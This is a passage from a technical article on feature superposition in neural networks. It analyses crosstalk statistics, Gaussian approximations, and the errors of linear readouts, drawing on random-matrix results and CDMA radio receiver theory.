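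Even full saturation does not show whether crosstalk resembles noise. Features can saturate in small groups such as the coin's two sides, where one feature causes all the crosstalk in another, or in one tight frame of 4096 features, where thousands of small overlaps contribute. The eigenvalues alone cannot distinguish these cases, so judging a placement also requires the individual overlaps. In an extreme example, four features lie on each of the 1024 axes. All nonzero eigenvalues are 4, as in any tight frame of this size, but each active feature causes a full-strength false reading in three others. Ivanov and colleagues note a milder case with eight directions in three dimensions. The corners of a cube and those of a square antiprism, which resembles a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees, can both form tight frames with the same eigenvalues, but toy models learn the antiprism. Each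 direction in the cube has an exact opposite, with overlap −1, while no overlap in the tight antiprism exceeds 0.81 in size.

### A tight frame only on average

Theorists sometimes replace the frame operator of a random placement with its average. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* to explain how superposition affects learning speed. They train a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" that multiplies each feature by a constant. The student is the toy autoencoder with a fixed random W and a trainable m-by-m matrix B between compression and expansion. Feature frequencies follow a power law, so a few features are common and most are rare.

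Without superposition, the student learns the common features first, and the loss falls as a power of training time, with an exponent that depends on the feature frequencies. In one case the predicted exponent is only 0.09. With superposition, the student learns all features at similar rates, and the exponent in the middle of training is close to 1 for all the frequencies tested.

To explain the similar rates, Chen and colleagues remove the bias and the ReLU and consider the limit of many more features than dimensions. For random unit directions,

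$$\mathbb{E}[WW^\top] = \frac{n}{m} I$$

If we substitute this average into the equation for B, along with a similar average for the matrix that weights each feature by its variance, all parts of B approach their targets at the same rate, proportional to (n/m)².

A single draw need not be a tight frame, even if the average over draws is proportional to the identity. For example, the average of $ww^\top$ over all directions of a random unit vector w is I/m, but any one draw has one eigenvalue of 1 and m − 1 eigenvalues of 0. This unevenness averages out because the crowded direction is different in each draw. A fixed W with a load of 4 also has eigenvalues between 1 and 9, although the eigenvalues of the average matrix are all 4.

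The difference affects the learning rates. If all features have the same variance, the linear equation gives each part of B a rate proportional to the product of two eigenvalues of F. At a load of 4, these products range from 1 to 81, while the averaged equation sets them all to 16. The approximation improves as the load grows, but Chen and colleagues fitted their exponents at loads from 2 to 8. Unequal frequencies make the approximation worse. When Chen and colleagues use frequencies proportional to $i^{-1.1}$, the most common of the 1024 features accounts for about 18 per cent of all activity, so the variance-weighted matrix has one very prominent direction in any single draw.

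Chen and colleagues present the linear calculation as intuition and say that it does not explain the exponent near 1, which appears only with the ReLU and the bias. When they trained W along with B, the exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08, and the loss, which is of order 0.01, fell by only about 0.001. The irregularities of a fixed random draw, which the averaged equation ignores, therefore seem to add little to the loss at this stage of training.

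### Spectra from trained networks

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) is one of the few published studies that compare the spectra of learned feature directions with the Marchenko–Pastur law. It treats the features of sparse autoencoders trained on a language model as a cloud of points. If the points were independent and Gaussian, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix would follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. The study found that the eigenvalues instead decay as a power law, so a few directions hold much of the spread and a long tail of directions holds little. The decay was much steeper than for the model's raw activations, and its slope varied by layer.

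This is evidence against uniformly random placement, at least for the directions that sparse autoencoders find. A shared lean towards one direction cannot explain the result, because computing a covariance matrix involves subtracting the mean. However, a sparse autoencoder only estimates the network's features, and its own training may shape the spectrum.

In Luisto's measurements of GPT-2, token embeddings have a mean overlap of 0.27, which implies that the largest eigenvalue makes up at least about 27 per cent of the total. If the total were spread evenly across the 768 dimensions, each eigenvalue would make up 0.13 per cent.

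A larger literature examines the spectra of weight matrices in trained layers. Ivanov and colleagues cite work by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who found that these spectra gradually depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law during training and develop power-law tails. A weight matrix transforms one activation into another, and its columns are generally not feature directions, so this work is only indirect evidence about overlaps between features.

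If feature directions have a power-law spectrum, assuming random placement may greatly underestimate their overlaps. Suppose the 1024 nonzero eigenvalues of the running example were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with the same sum of 4096. The total squared overlap would be about thirty times that of random placement, and the typical overlap would rise from 0.031 to 0.17.

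## When does the summed crosstalk follow a Gaussian curve?

A feature's total squared overlap with the others determines the variance of its crosstalk, but not the shape of the distribution, which affects how often large errors occur. Crosstalk with a variance of about 1/64 might follow a bell curve and hardly ever reach 0.5, or it might be 1 on one input in 64 and zero on the rest.

### The variance

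The crosstalk on feature i is the sum

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}\, x_j$$

Write v for the value of an active feature. Each $x_j$ equals v with probability p and zero otherwise, so its mean square is $p\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]$. Under random placement, each overlap has mean zero and mean square 1/m, and the overlaps of feature i with two different features are uncorrelated. The cross terms in the square of the sum therefore average to zero, which leaves

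$$\mathrm{Var}(c_i) = \frac{(n-1)\,p\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{m} \approx \frac{k\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{m}$$

where k = np is the average number of active features. In the running example, with on/off features, this is 16/1024, and the standard deviation is 0.125.

The effect of adding features depends on whether p or k stays fixed. If p is fixed, the variance is proportional to the load n/m, because adding features also increases the number active. Doubling n to 8192 in the running example raises k to 32 and the standard deviation to 0.177. If k is fixed, the variance doesn't depend on n, so with 16 features active, a layer with a million features has the same crosstalk variance as one with 4096.

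The size of the noise also depends on the strengths of the active features. In the running example, the standard deviation would be 0.072 with values spread uniformly from 0 to 1, as in *The Persian Rug*, and 0.144 with values spread uniformly from 0 to 2, as in *Emergent phases of superposition*. Relative to the average active value, the noise is the same in both cases.

These figures average over placements, but a network has only one. For a fixed placement, the variance over inputs is

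$$\left(p\,\mathbb{E}[v^2] - p^2\bar{v}^2\right)\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}^2$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean value of an active feature. The sum of squares differs from feature to feature, though not by much in a large random placement. In the running example it is 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the noise on nearly all of the 4096 features has a standard deviation between 0.12 and 0.13.

### The constant offset

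When feature values are nonnegative, the crosstalk in a fixed placement has a constant offset of $p\,\bar v \sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}$. A bias can cancel this offset, so Cowsik and colleagues treat the noise as having mean zero.

Training can make the offset almost the same for every feature. Guo and colleagues trained toy autoencoders whose feature directions were constrained to equal length, and found that the mean overlap reached −1/(n − 1). This is the lowest possible value, because the squared length of the sum of all n unit directions is n plus n(n − 1) times the mean overlap, which can't be negative. At the minimum, the directions sum to zero, so each feature's overlaps with all the others sum to −1. The offset is then $-p\bar v$ for every feature, or −0.004 for on/off features with p = 1/256, and a single shared bias removes it.

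A bias can cancel the average offset, but not the variation caused by changes in the number of active features. If all directions lean towards a common one, with a mean overlap of 1/32, the average offset is 0.5. The number of active features has a standard deviation of 4, so an error of about 4/32 = 0.125 remains after the bias is applied. This error is as large as the ordinary crosstalk, and it pushes all the readings in the same direction on any one input.

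### Exactly k active features, averaged over placements

Take an inactive feature i, and let exactly k on/off features be active. The crosstalk is the inner product of $w_i$ with the activation h, or

$$c_i = \|h\| \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between them. Under random placement, $w_i$ is independent of h, so cos θ has the same distribution as the overlap between two random directions. That distribution is already close to Gaussian in high dimensions.

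The summed crosstalk is therefore near-Gaussian even for k = 1, without averaging over features. The central limit theorem applies to the sum over m coordinates in each inner product. Adding more active features mainly makes h longer. With 16 active features, its length is about 4 and varies by about 2 per cent between placements.

Excess kurtosis is one measure of the remaining difference. It is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3, and it is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with fatter tails. For one overlap in m dimensions it is −6/(m + 2), or about −0.006 for m = 1024. For a sum of k overlaps, this value is divided by k.

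Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, checked the Gaussian tails by simulation. Each trial set k features to 1, with k from 2 to 24, in a layer with 512 to 4096 features and 64 to 512 dimensions. A trial failed if any reading was off by more than a tolerance between 0.1 and 0.9. To predict the failure rate, Vompa added up the Gaussian tail probabilities of all the readings, counting k sources of crosstalk for an inactive feature and k − 1 for an active one.

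With 40,000 trials per setting, the predicted and measured rates converged as failures became rare. Vompa compared them only where at least 100 trials had failed, so the comparison covers failure rates down to 0.25 per cent. When failures are common, several readings often fail together, and adding their probabilities overestimates the rate. With k = 2 the overestimate persists, because the two active features disturb each other through the same overlap, so the sum counts one event twice.

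In the main test, the coordinates of each direction all had the same size and random signs. Directions built from Gaussian or Laplace-distributed numbers gave similar results, so the agreement with a Gaussian curve does not depend on placing the directions exactly uniformly.

Vompa also proves a bound that needs no approximation. For random directions and active values of at most 1 in size, the chance that the crosstalk on a given feature reaches ε in absolute value is at most

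$$2\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2k}$$

The bound has the same exponent as the Gaussian tail. In the running example with exactly 16 active features, the bound for ε = 0.5 is 0.00067, about ten times the Gaussian estimate of 0.000063.

### One fixed placement, averaged over inputs

In a trained network the placement is fixed and possibly far from random, so the individual overlaps may not follow a Gaussian curve. If they don't, the Gaussian shape has to come from adding up many active features. Suppose every overlap is either +δ or −δ. With one active feature, the crosstalk can take only those two values. With 16 active features, it can take 17 values from −16δ to 16δ, and its histogram begins to look Gaussian.

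The central limit theorem for terms of unequal size requires that no small group of them dominates. A common way to make this precise is the Lyapunov condition. If the features are active independently, the crosstalk on feature i, shifted to mean zero and scaled to variance one, approaches a Gaussian whenever

$$\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{E}\left|G_{ij}(x_j - \mathbb{E}x_j)\right|^3}{\left(\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)\right)^{3/2}} \to 0$$

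If all features have the same distribution, this ratio splits into a part that depends only on the overlaps and a part that depends only on the inputs:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} |G_{ij}|^3}{\left(\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}^2\right)^{3/2}}}_{\Lambda_i} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}|x-\mathbb{E}x|^3}{\mathrm{Var}(x)^{3/2}}$$

The overlap part, $\Lambda_i$, is 1 if feature i overlaps with only one other feature, and falls to $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ if all its overlaps have the same size. Under random placement it is about $1.6/\sqrt n$, or 0.025 in the running example. The input part is about $1/\sqrt p$ for sparse on/off features, or 16. The product of the two parts is about $1.6/\sqrt k$, or 0.4. How close the sum is to a Gaussian therefore depends on the number of active features, not on the thousands of inactive ones.

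A few dominant overlaps can keep the crosstalk from following a Gaussian curve, as happens when four features share each of the 1024 axes. Each feature then has an overlap of 1 with three others and 0 with the rest, so $\Lambda_i$ is 0.58 and the full ratio is about 9. The standard deviation of the crosstalk is 0.108, lower than under random placement, but the crosstalk is exactly zero on 98.8 per cent of inputs and at least 1 on the remaining 1.2 per cent.

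Berry–Esseen bounds turn the same ratio into a limit on the error of the Gaussian approximation. *Gaussian Approximation for the Wireless Multi-access Interference Distribution and Its Applications* (2012) applies them to a radio receiver that picks up interference from many transmitters. The bound shrinks with the square root of transmitter density, much as the ratio above shrinks with the square root of k. It is also tighter when fading, the random variation in signal strength, has a narrower range. For features, this corresponds to active values that differ less.

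The error in any cumulative probability is at most 0.4785 times the ratio. For the running example, averaged over placements so that all terms have the same distribution, this bound is 0.19. A second version of the bound tightens with distance from the mean, but it is still about 0.2 at four standard deviations, where the actual probability is about one in ten thousand. These bounds prove convergence, but with 16 active features they are far too loose to predict how often large errors occur.

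### A varying number of active features

Vompa's simulations fix the number of active features. If features are active independently, that number varies between inputs, and so does the spread of the crosstalk. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.094 on an input with 9 active features and 0.156 on an input with 25. For each number of active features, the crosstalk is close to Gaussian, but its distribution over all inputs has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a Gaussian of the same variance.

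The formula $c_i = \|h\|\cos\theta$ gives the size of the effect. The squared length of h is close to S, the sum of v² over the active features. Mixing Gaussians whose variances are proportional to S produces an excess kurtosis of $3\,\mathrm{Var}(S)/\mathbb{E}[S]^2$. For sparse, independent features, S has mean $k\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]$ and variance of about $k\,\mathbb{E}[v^4]$, so

$$\text{excess kurtosis} \approx \frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[v^4]}{k\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]^2}$$

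For on/off features, the excess kurtosis is 3/k, or 0.19 in the running example, and comes entirely from variation in the number of active features. If active values are uniform between 0 and some maximum, it rises to 5.4/k because the strengths vary too.

An excess of 0.19 hardly changes the centre of the distribution, but its effect grows quickly further from the centre. For the running example, the table gives the chance that crosstalk on an inactive feature exceeds a given level, calculated by averaging the Gaussian tail over the number of active features.

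| Crosstalk above | Standard deviations | Single Gaussian, per million | Varying number active, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 22,750 | 23,600 | 1.04 |
| 0.375 | 3 | 1,350 | 1,930 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 94 | 3 |
| 0.625 | 5 | 0.29 | 3.0 | 10 |

Both columns assume the same variance. At a level of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, the single Gaussian underestimates the number of false readings by a factor of three. With about 4080 inactive features per input, it predicts one false reading per eight inputs, while the mixture predicts one per two or three.

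The false readings also cluster in inputs with many active features. Inputs with 20 or more active features make up 19 per cent of the total but produce 72 per cent of the readings above 0.5. A layer would need about 280 active features to bring the single Gaussian's error at four standard deviations below 10 per cent.

The factor of 3 in the kurtosis formula comes from the variation among the overlaps of a random placement. For a fixed placement with positive and negative overlaps in balance, the number that takes its place is

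$$\frac{n\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}^4}{\left(\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}^2\right)^2}$$

which falls to 1 if all overlaps have the same size. Liu and colleagues found that in toy models trained to store many features in superposition, squared overlaps among the features with the longest vectors vary less than those of random directions. For crosstalk among these features, the tails should therefore be somewhat thinner than the table suggests.

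Many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales an activation to the fixed length √m. Vompa notes that this multiplies signal and crosstalk by the same factor, so their ratio on any one input stays the same. Under random placement, the rescaled crosstalk on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of 1 on every input, and its distribution is close to a single Gaussian. The signal, however, shrinks as more features become active. In the running example, it falls from about 8 with 16 active features to 6.5 with 24. A fixed threshold applied after normalization would therefore produce false readings at close to the Gaussian rate, but it would miss more active features on inputs where many are active.

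### Measurements on trained autoencoders

Cowsik and colleagues tested whether training produces the conditions for Gaussian crosstalk. They trained autoencoders on independent features with active values between 0 and 1, using a grid of values of p and m/n, and repeated this at increasing sizes. Each model's expanding and compressing matrices multiply to give an n-by-n matrix W, which replaces the Gram matrix. The off-diagonal entries of W determine the crosstalk.

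One reported model has 512 features and p = 4.5 per cent, so about 23 features are active per input. Its diagonal entries average 1.29 and its biases average −0.18, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. The off-diagonal entries are much smaller, scatter around zero and look like noise. The model thus handles every feature in nearly the same way, although nothing in the training required this.

To check for dominant overlaps, they calculated the overlap part of the Lyapunov ratio, $\Lambda_i$, for every row of $W$ and recorded the largest value, $\Lambda$.

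Among small models, only those trained with large p had off-diagonal entries of nearly uniform size. As n grew, Λ fell towards zero across the grid, including for sparse inputs. Because Λ measures the worst row, no feature in the large models can get most of its crosstalk from just a few others.

Some of this fall would happen even if the features were placed at random. For a typical row, the statistic would then drop from 0.14 with 128 features to 0.018 with 8192, because there are more terms. The result is informative because it shows that training doesn't prevent the fall, as it would if it gave each feature a few close partners and kept them as the model grew.

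Cowsik and colleagues also measured how much the noise variance differs between features, using the sum of squared off-diagonal entries in each row. These differences also shrank with model size, and at 8192 features the variances were nearly identical throughout the grid. In a random placement, by comparison, the row sums differ between features by about 12 per cent at n = 128 and by 1.6 per cent at n = 8192. The diagonal entries showed a similar trend. At 128 features they varied most when p and m/n were both small, and the researchers suspect that the off-diagonal contributions fluctuate more in such small matrices.

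These measurements support the Gaussian model under the conditions of the experiment. Λ depends only on the weights, but the full Lyapunov ratio also depends on p, and is about $1.3\,\Lambda/\sqrt p$ for active values between 0 and 1. If p stays fixed while n grows, as in these experiments, the ratio falls in proportion to Λ. With p = 4.5 per cent, a model with 8192 features has about 369 active on an average input, which is plenty for a good approximation.

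If k stays fixed instead, Λ can still fall to zero while the full ratio does not. In a random placement with on/off features and k = 16, the ratio stays near 0.4 and the excess kurtosis near 0.19, however large n becomes. A small Λ in a large layer therefore does not by itself justify assuming Gaussian tails when only a few features are active at once. The hand-built weights, which are not random, also rely on summing over many active features to make their noise Gaussian.

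### The assumptions in *Emergent phases of superposition*

Guo and colleagues assume that the mean number of active features is much larger than 1 and, for their simplest formulas, that the standard deviation of this number is much smaller than its mean. For sparse, independent features, the second condition follows from the first, since the standard deviation is about $\sqrt k$ for a mean of $k$, which makes their ratio about $1/\sqrt k$. This ratio is 0.25 in the running example and 0.14 in their main experiments, which have 50 active features on average.

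Cowsik and colleagues reach the same regime by letting n grow at fixed p, which makes k grow too. Neither argument applies to a layer where k stays small.

When features are correlated, one of the two conditions can hold without the other. To study this, Guo and colleagues drew the number of active features from a distribution with adjustable spread, then chose that many features uniformly at random. The mean number was 20. Independent features would give a variance of about 20, and the researchers raised it to as much as 200. By the mixture formula, the excess kurtosis of the crosstalk under random placement would then rise from 0.27 to about 1.6. The variance of the crosstalk would hardly change, because it depends on the mean number of active features. A Gaussian with the right variance could therefore badly underestimate the tails on data where some inputs have many more active features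 than others. In the trained models, the loss rose with the spread in the number of active features, as the researchers' theory predicts.

Their numerical calculations of the loss do allow for a varying number of active features, by using a separate Gaussian for each possible number and averaging the results. This accounts for 3/k of the excess kurtosis of 5.4/k. The remaining 2.4/k comes from the varying strengths of the active features, which they include only in the variance.

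Another test compared the assumed curve with noise built from measured overlaps. Each noise sample was the sum of ten overlaps drawn from the whole matrix of a model with 10,000 features, each multiplied by a random active value. With random directions, the noise was very close to Gaussian. With trained directions of equal length, it was close to Gaussian when m was small compared with n, but became lopsided as m grew, with a thinner tail on the positive side. The thinner tail lowers the loss because a negative bias and a ReLU already remove most other crosstalk on inactive features.

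In a trained layer, the Gaussian model can therefore err in either direction. It underestimates large positive crosstalk if the number of active features varies a lot, and overestimates it if training has thinned the positive tail. The reconstruction shows only the effect of training, because it always adds exactly ten terms. For random directions, summing exactly ten terms gives an excess kurtosis of 0.24, which is easy to miss in a plotted curve. Independent features with an average of ten active would give 0.54.

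## How does a linear readout's error grow with the load?

The shape of the crosstalk distribution affects how often large errors occur, but not the average squared error, which depends only on variances. For independent features of equal variance, one can therefore calculate that average without assuming that the crosstalk is Gaussian.

A readout's unexplained fraction is its mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. It is 0 for a perfect readout and 1 for a readout that always outputs the feature's mean. A linear readout multiplies the activation by fixed weights and may add a constant. The constant cancels any average error, so the means do not affect the results below.

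### Reading along the feature's own direction

The error of the tied readout is the crosstalk, $\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}x_j$. Its variance is the feature variance times the feature's total squared overlap with the others. Under random placement that total averages

$$\frac{n-1}{m}$$

which is therefore the unexplained fraction. It grows in proportion to the load and passes 1 as soon as n exceeds m + 1. In the running example it is 4.0, so the readout has four times the squared error of guessing the mean.

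This happens even though a typical crosstalk is 1/8 and the signal is 1, because each feature is inactive on 255 of every 256 inputs, and guessing the mean is almost exactly right on those inputs. The feature's variance is only 0.0039, while the crosstalk has variance 0.0156 on nearly every input. Making the features sparser doesn't help when n and m stay fixed, because the two variances shrink together and the unexplained fraction of a linear readout doesn't depend on p.

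Multiplying the readout by a gain g below 1 reduces the crosstalk but also shrinks the signal. The unexplained fraction becomes

$$(1-g)^2 + g^2\,\frac{n-1}{m}$$

which is smallest at $g = m/(n-1+m)$, where it equals

$$\frac{n-1}{n-1+m}$$

This never exceeds 1. In the running example, the best gain is 0.20 and the unexplained fraction is 0.80. An active feature now produces a reading about 0.2 above that of an inactive one, with typical crosstalk of about 0.025. Four fifths of the squared error comes from this shrinking of active features and one fifth from crosstalk. Rescaling leaves the signal at eight times the typical crosstalk, the same ratio as before, so squared error is a poor guide to whether one can tell an active feature from an inactive one.

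For a fixed placement, each feature's best gain is its fractional dimensionality, $1/\sum_j G_{ij}^2$. With that gain, the tied readout explains exactly this fraction of the feature's variance. For three evenly spaced directions in the plane, the fraction is 2/3, so the readout leaves one third unexplained.

### The best linear readout

A readout can also use a direction $v_i$ that differs from the feature's own. If V is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the readouts are $V^\top W x$. The unexplained fraction, averaged over features, is the sum of the squared entries of $V^\top W - I$, divided by n.

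The matrix $V^\top W$ has rank at most m, because everything passes through m numbers. Shi and colleagues use a standard fact about matrices here: the closest matrix of rank m to the n-by-n identity still misses it by a total squared distance of n − m. The average unexplained fraction of any linear readout is therefore at least

$$1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

Every placement whose directions span the space reaches this bound. The best readout recovers exactly the part of the input that lies in the span of the m eigenvectors of G with nonzero eigenvalues, and loses the part in the span of the other n − m. Wu and Verdú (2011), in *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, describe the same bound as the part of the input that the encoding matrix maps to zero. Since the features are independent and have equal variance, each eigenvector has an equal share of the total variance, so the total error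 doesn't depend on which eigenvectors the placement preserves.

In the running example, the floor on the average unexplained fraction is 0.75. Random placement, a tight frame and the layer with four features on each axis all reach it, although the last gives full-strength false readings. So does dedicated storage, which gives 1024 features an axis each and drops the other 3072. The placements differ in how they spread the error. With dedicated storage the unexplained fraction is 0 for the stored features and 1 for the rest, while with random placement it is between 0.74 and 0.76 for nearly every feature. In each case the explained variance, summed over all features, equals the variance of 1024 features, and adding more features to the layer only divides the same total among more of them.

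The table gives the unexplained fractions for large layers without noise.

| Load n/m | Tied, gain 1, random placement | Tied, gain 1, tight frame | Tied, best gain, random placement | Best linear readout, any full-rank placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 0.941 | 0.938 |

With gain 1, the error grows without limit. With a suitable gain, it levels off just below 1. At high load, the error is nearly the same whether the readout uses the feature's own direction or the best one.

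Shi and colleagues compare the tied readout with the best linear readout at a tight frame and find that the tied error is larger by a factor of n/m. At a load of 4 this is the ratio of 3 to 0.75. The comparison keeps the tied readout at gain 1. In general the best readout direction for feature i is $F^{-1}w_i$, where F is the frame operator $WW^\top$. At a tight frame F is n/m times the identity, so the best direction is

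$$F^{-1}w_i = \frac{m}{n}\,w_i$$

which is the feature's own direction, rescaled by m/n. Applying a gain of 1/4 to the tied readout gives an unexplained fraction of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75, and the factor of 4 disappears. It was the price of the wrong gain, and reading along the feature's own direction cost nothing. A tied linear autoencoder can even supply this gain itself, by shortening every column of W from 1 to 1/2.

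Under random placement, $F^{-1}w_i$ points in a slightly different direction from $w_i$, so a rescaled tied readout has a larger error than the best linear readout (0.80 compared with 0.75 at a load of 4). The two errors are equal when each feature lies in a single eigenspace of $F$, which is the condition for the fractional dimensionalities to add up to $m$. In the toy models where Ivanov and colleagues verified this condition, a tied readout with the right gain for each feature is therefore nearly as good as any linear readout.

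These results are compatible with theorems in which a single linear map reads a huge number of features, because those theorems bound the absolute error, while the unexplained fraction measures error relative to a feature's variance. Shi and colleagues cite one by Garg and colleagues, in which every reading must be within ε of the true value whenever at most k features are active with values between −1 and 1. A width of order $k^2\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, so for fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. Suppose 16 features are active on average and n rises to a million while m stays at 1024. The typical crosstalk is still 1/8, but each feature's variance falls to 0.000016, and the unexplained fraction of the best linear readout is 0.999.

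### Noise and the spectrum

Without noise, the best linear readout can amplify a weakly stored pattern at no cost, which is why the eigenvalues drop out of its error. Suppose instead that the activation also contains independent random noise, or other content that behaves like noise:

$$h = Wx + \xi$$

Let every coordinate of ξ have the same variance, and write ν for that variance divided by the variance of a feature. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the activation stores the amount of pattern u in the input multiplied by √λ. The patterns are uncorrelated and occupy perpendicular directions in the activation space, so the readout can estimate each one separately. Relative to noise of variance ν, the stored signal has variance λ, and the best estimate leaves a fraction ν/(ν + λ) of the pattern's variance unexplained. Averaging over all n patterns gives

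$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\frac{\nu}{\nu+\lambda_a} \;=\; 1-\frac{m}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\frac{\nu}{\nu+\lambda_a}$$

where the last sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues. Only the spectrum of G matters here, so two placements with the same eigenvalues have the same average error even if their individual overlaps look very different.

As a function of λ, the fraction ν/(ν + λ) is convex: it falls steeply at first and then levels off. Crowded directions therefore gain less than sparse directions lose. With ν = 1, eigenvalues of 1 and 7 leave 0.5 and 0.125, which average 0.31, while two eigenvalues of 4 leave 0.2 each. Since the nonzero eigenvalues of unit directions have a fixed sum, the error is smallest at a tight frame, where the unexplained fraction is

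$$1-\frac{1}{\alpha+\nu}$$

where α stands for the load n/m.

For random placement the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Wu and Verdú give the resulting error in closed form for large random matrices. Converted to unit-length directions, it is

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(\alpha-1-\nu+\sqrt{(\alpha-1)^2+2(\alpha+1)\nu+\nu^2}\right)$$

In the running example, ν = 1 means noise with a standard deviation of 0.062 in each coordinate. This noise adds half as much to a tied readout as typical crosstalk does. The best linear readout then leaves 0.809 unexplained under random placement and 0.800 at a tight frame. The next table repeats the comparison at other loads, all with ν = 1.

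| Load n/m | Tied, best gain, random placement | Best linear, random placement | Best linear, tight frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| 16 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The advantage of a tight frame is largest near a load of 1. With weak noise (ν = 0.01) and as many features as dimensions, perpendicular directions leave 0.0099 unexplained, while random ones leave 0.095. Random directions do worse because a square random matrix has some eigenvalues very close to zero, and recovering the patterns stored in the corresponding directions also amplifies the noise. Wu and Verdú conclude that random matrices are much worse than optimal ones unless the number of measurements is far below or far above the number of unknowns. At a load of 4 the smallest eigenvalue is about 1, so the difference is modest, and the error added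 by weak noise is a third larger with random directions than with a tight frame.

Their optimum covers all linear encoders with the same total squared length, including those with columns of unequal length. Dedicated storage also ties with the tight frame here if the 1024 stored features have columns of length 2 and the rest have length 0. Each stored feature then has an unexplained fraction of 1/5, and the average over all 4096 is again 0.800. With noise, an even spectrum gives the lowest error, and an encoder can have one without superposition.

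Wu and Verdú also show that Gaussian values are the least favourable case. For Gaussian features, no decoder can beat the best linear one, so the last two columns of the table are limits for any decoder. The best linear decoder's error depends only on the features' variance, so sparse features with the same variance give the same error, but a nonlinear decoder may do better on them.

### Random codes in radio

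In the late 1990s, radio engineers worked out the case where users have random code sequences. Tse and Hanly (1999), in *Linear Multiuser Receivers*, studied the matched filter, which is the tied readout, alongside two receivers that account for the other users' codes. They measured performance by the signal-to-interference ratio, β, which is the variance of the wanted part of a readout divided by the variance of everything else in it. With the best gain, the unexplained fraction is 1/(1 + β).

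Because of self-averaging, β approaches a fixed value in large systems. For the matched filter with users of equal strength, this value is $1/(\nu+\alpha)$, in which each interfering user counts at full strength. For the best linear receiver it is the solution of

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\nu + \dfrac{\alpha}{1+\beta}}$$

a formula that Tse, in *Multiuser Receivers, Random Matrices and Free Probability*, derives from the limiting spectrum of the interference. Each interfering user now counts for only 1/(1 + β) of its strength. This is the same number as the unexplained fraction, so the part of another feature that still disturbs the reading is as large as the part that a linear readout cannot estimate. For the running example with ν = 1, β is 0.236 and each other feature counts for 0.809 of its variance. Solving the equation for general α and ν gives Wu and Verdú's closed form again.

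Tse and Hanly explain why the best linear receiver keeps its advantage over the matched filter in a large system. When the numbers of users and dimensions grow together, some directions remain more crowded than others, and the best linear receiver gives the crowded ones less weight. A few users in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, whereas the interference from very many users in a few dimensions averages out evenly over all directions, leaving no room to improve on the matched filter.

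The best linear receiver's advantage over the matched filter is much larger when features differ in strength. Under the matched filter, a feature with 100 times the usual variance disturbs the others 100 times as much. The best linear receiver reduces this effect to $100/(1+100\beta)$, about 4 in the running example, and the effect cannot exceed 1/β, or 4.2, however strong the feature is. The equal-variance tables therefore understate the benefit of a better readout direction when a few features dominate the activity, as in the power-law data of Chen and colleagues.

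Tse and Hanly also studied the decorrelator, which projects out all the other users. It works only when there are fewer users than dimensions. Beyond that point, the other users' codes span the whole space, so projecting them out also removes the wanted signal. A layer in superposition always has more features than dimensions, so its readouts can keep some signal only by letting some crosstalk through.

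Their results on user capacity give the highest load at which every user can reach a target β when noise is negligible. This limit is 1/β for the matched filter and 1 + 1/β for the best linear receiver, exactly one more user per dimension. Explaining 90 per cent of each feature's variance requires a β of 9, so a layer with 1024 dimensions can hold about 114 randomly placed features with the tied readout and about 1,140 with the best linear one. Even with the best weights, it is therefore almost impossible for a linear readout to recover features in superposition with low squared error.

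Choosing the codes well allows the matched filter to reach the limit of 1 + 1/β, but does not raise that limit. *Optimal sequences, power control, and user capacity of synchronous CDMA systems* (1999) shows that with the best allocation of codes and powers, the best linear receiver for each user is the matched filter. For equally strong features, this fact also removes the factor of n/m from the comparison by Shi and colleagues.

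The limits describe infinitely large systems. In one simulated draw by Tse and Hanly, with 80 users and codes of length 128, individual users' ratios scattered by about 1 decibel, or roughly 25 per cent, around the predicted value. The ratios in a layer with 1024 dimensions should lie closer to the prediction. Verdú and Shamai (1999), in *Spectral Efficiency of CDMA with Random Spreading*, obtained the equal-strength results independently. They also showed that codes with random ±1 entries and codes drawn uniformly from a sphere have the same limiting spectrum, so the limits don't depend on exactly how the random directions are drawn.

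Verdú and Shamai calculated the total information that all users together can transmit per dimension. With matched filters and random codes, this total rises with the load but never exceeds 0.72 bits. If the features had Gaussian values and there were no noise, tied readouts would give 0.64 bits per dimension at a load of 4 and 0.70 at a load of 16, so quadrupling the features would add only 9 per cent. With an optimal decoder that processes all users jointly, the total has no ceiling. Random codes then lose at most half of what optimal codes achieve, and the loss vanishes at high load.

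### Does squared error favour superposition?

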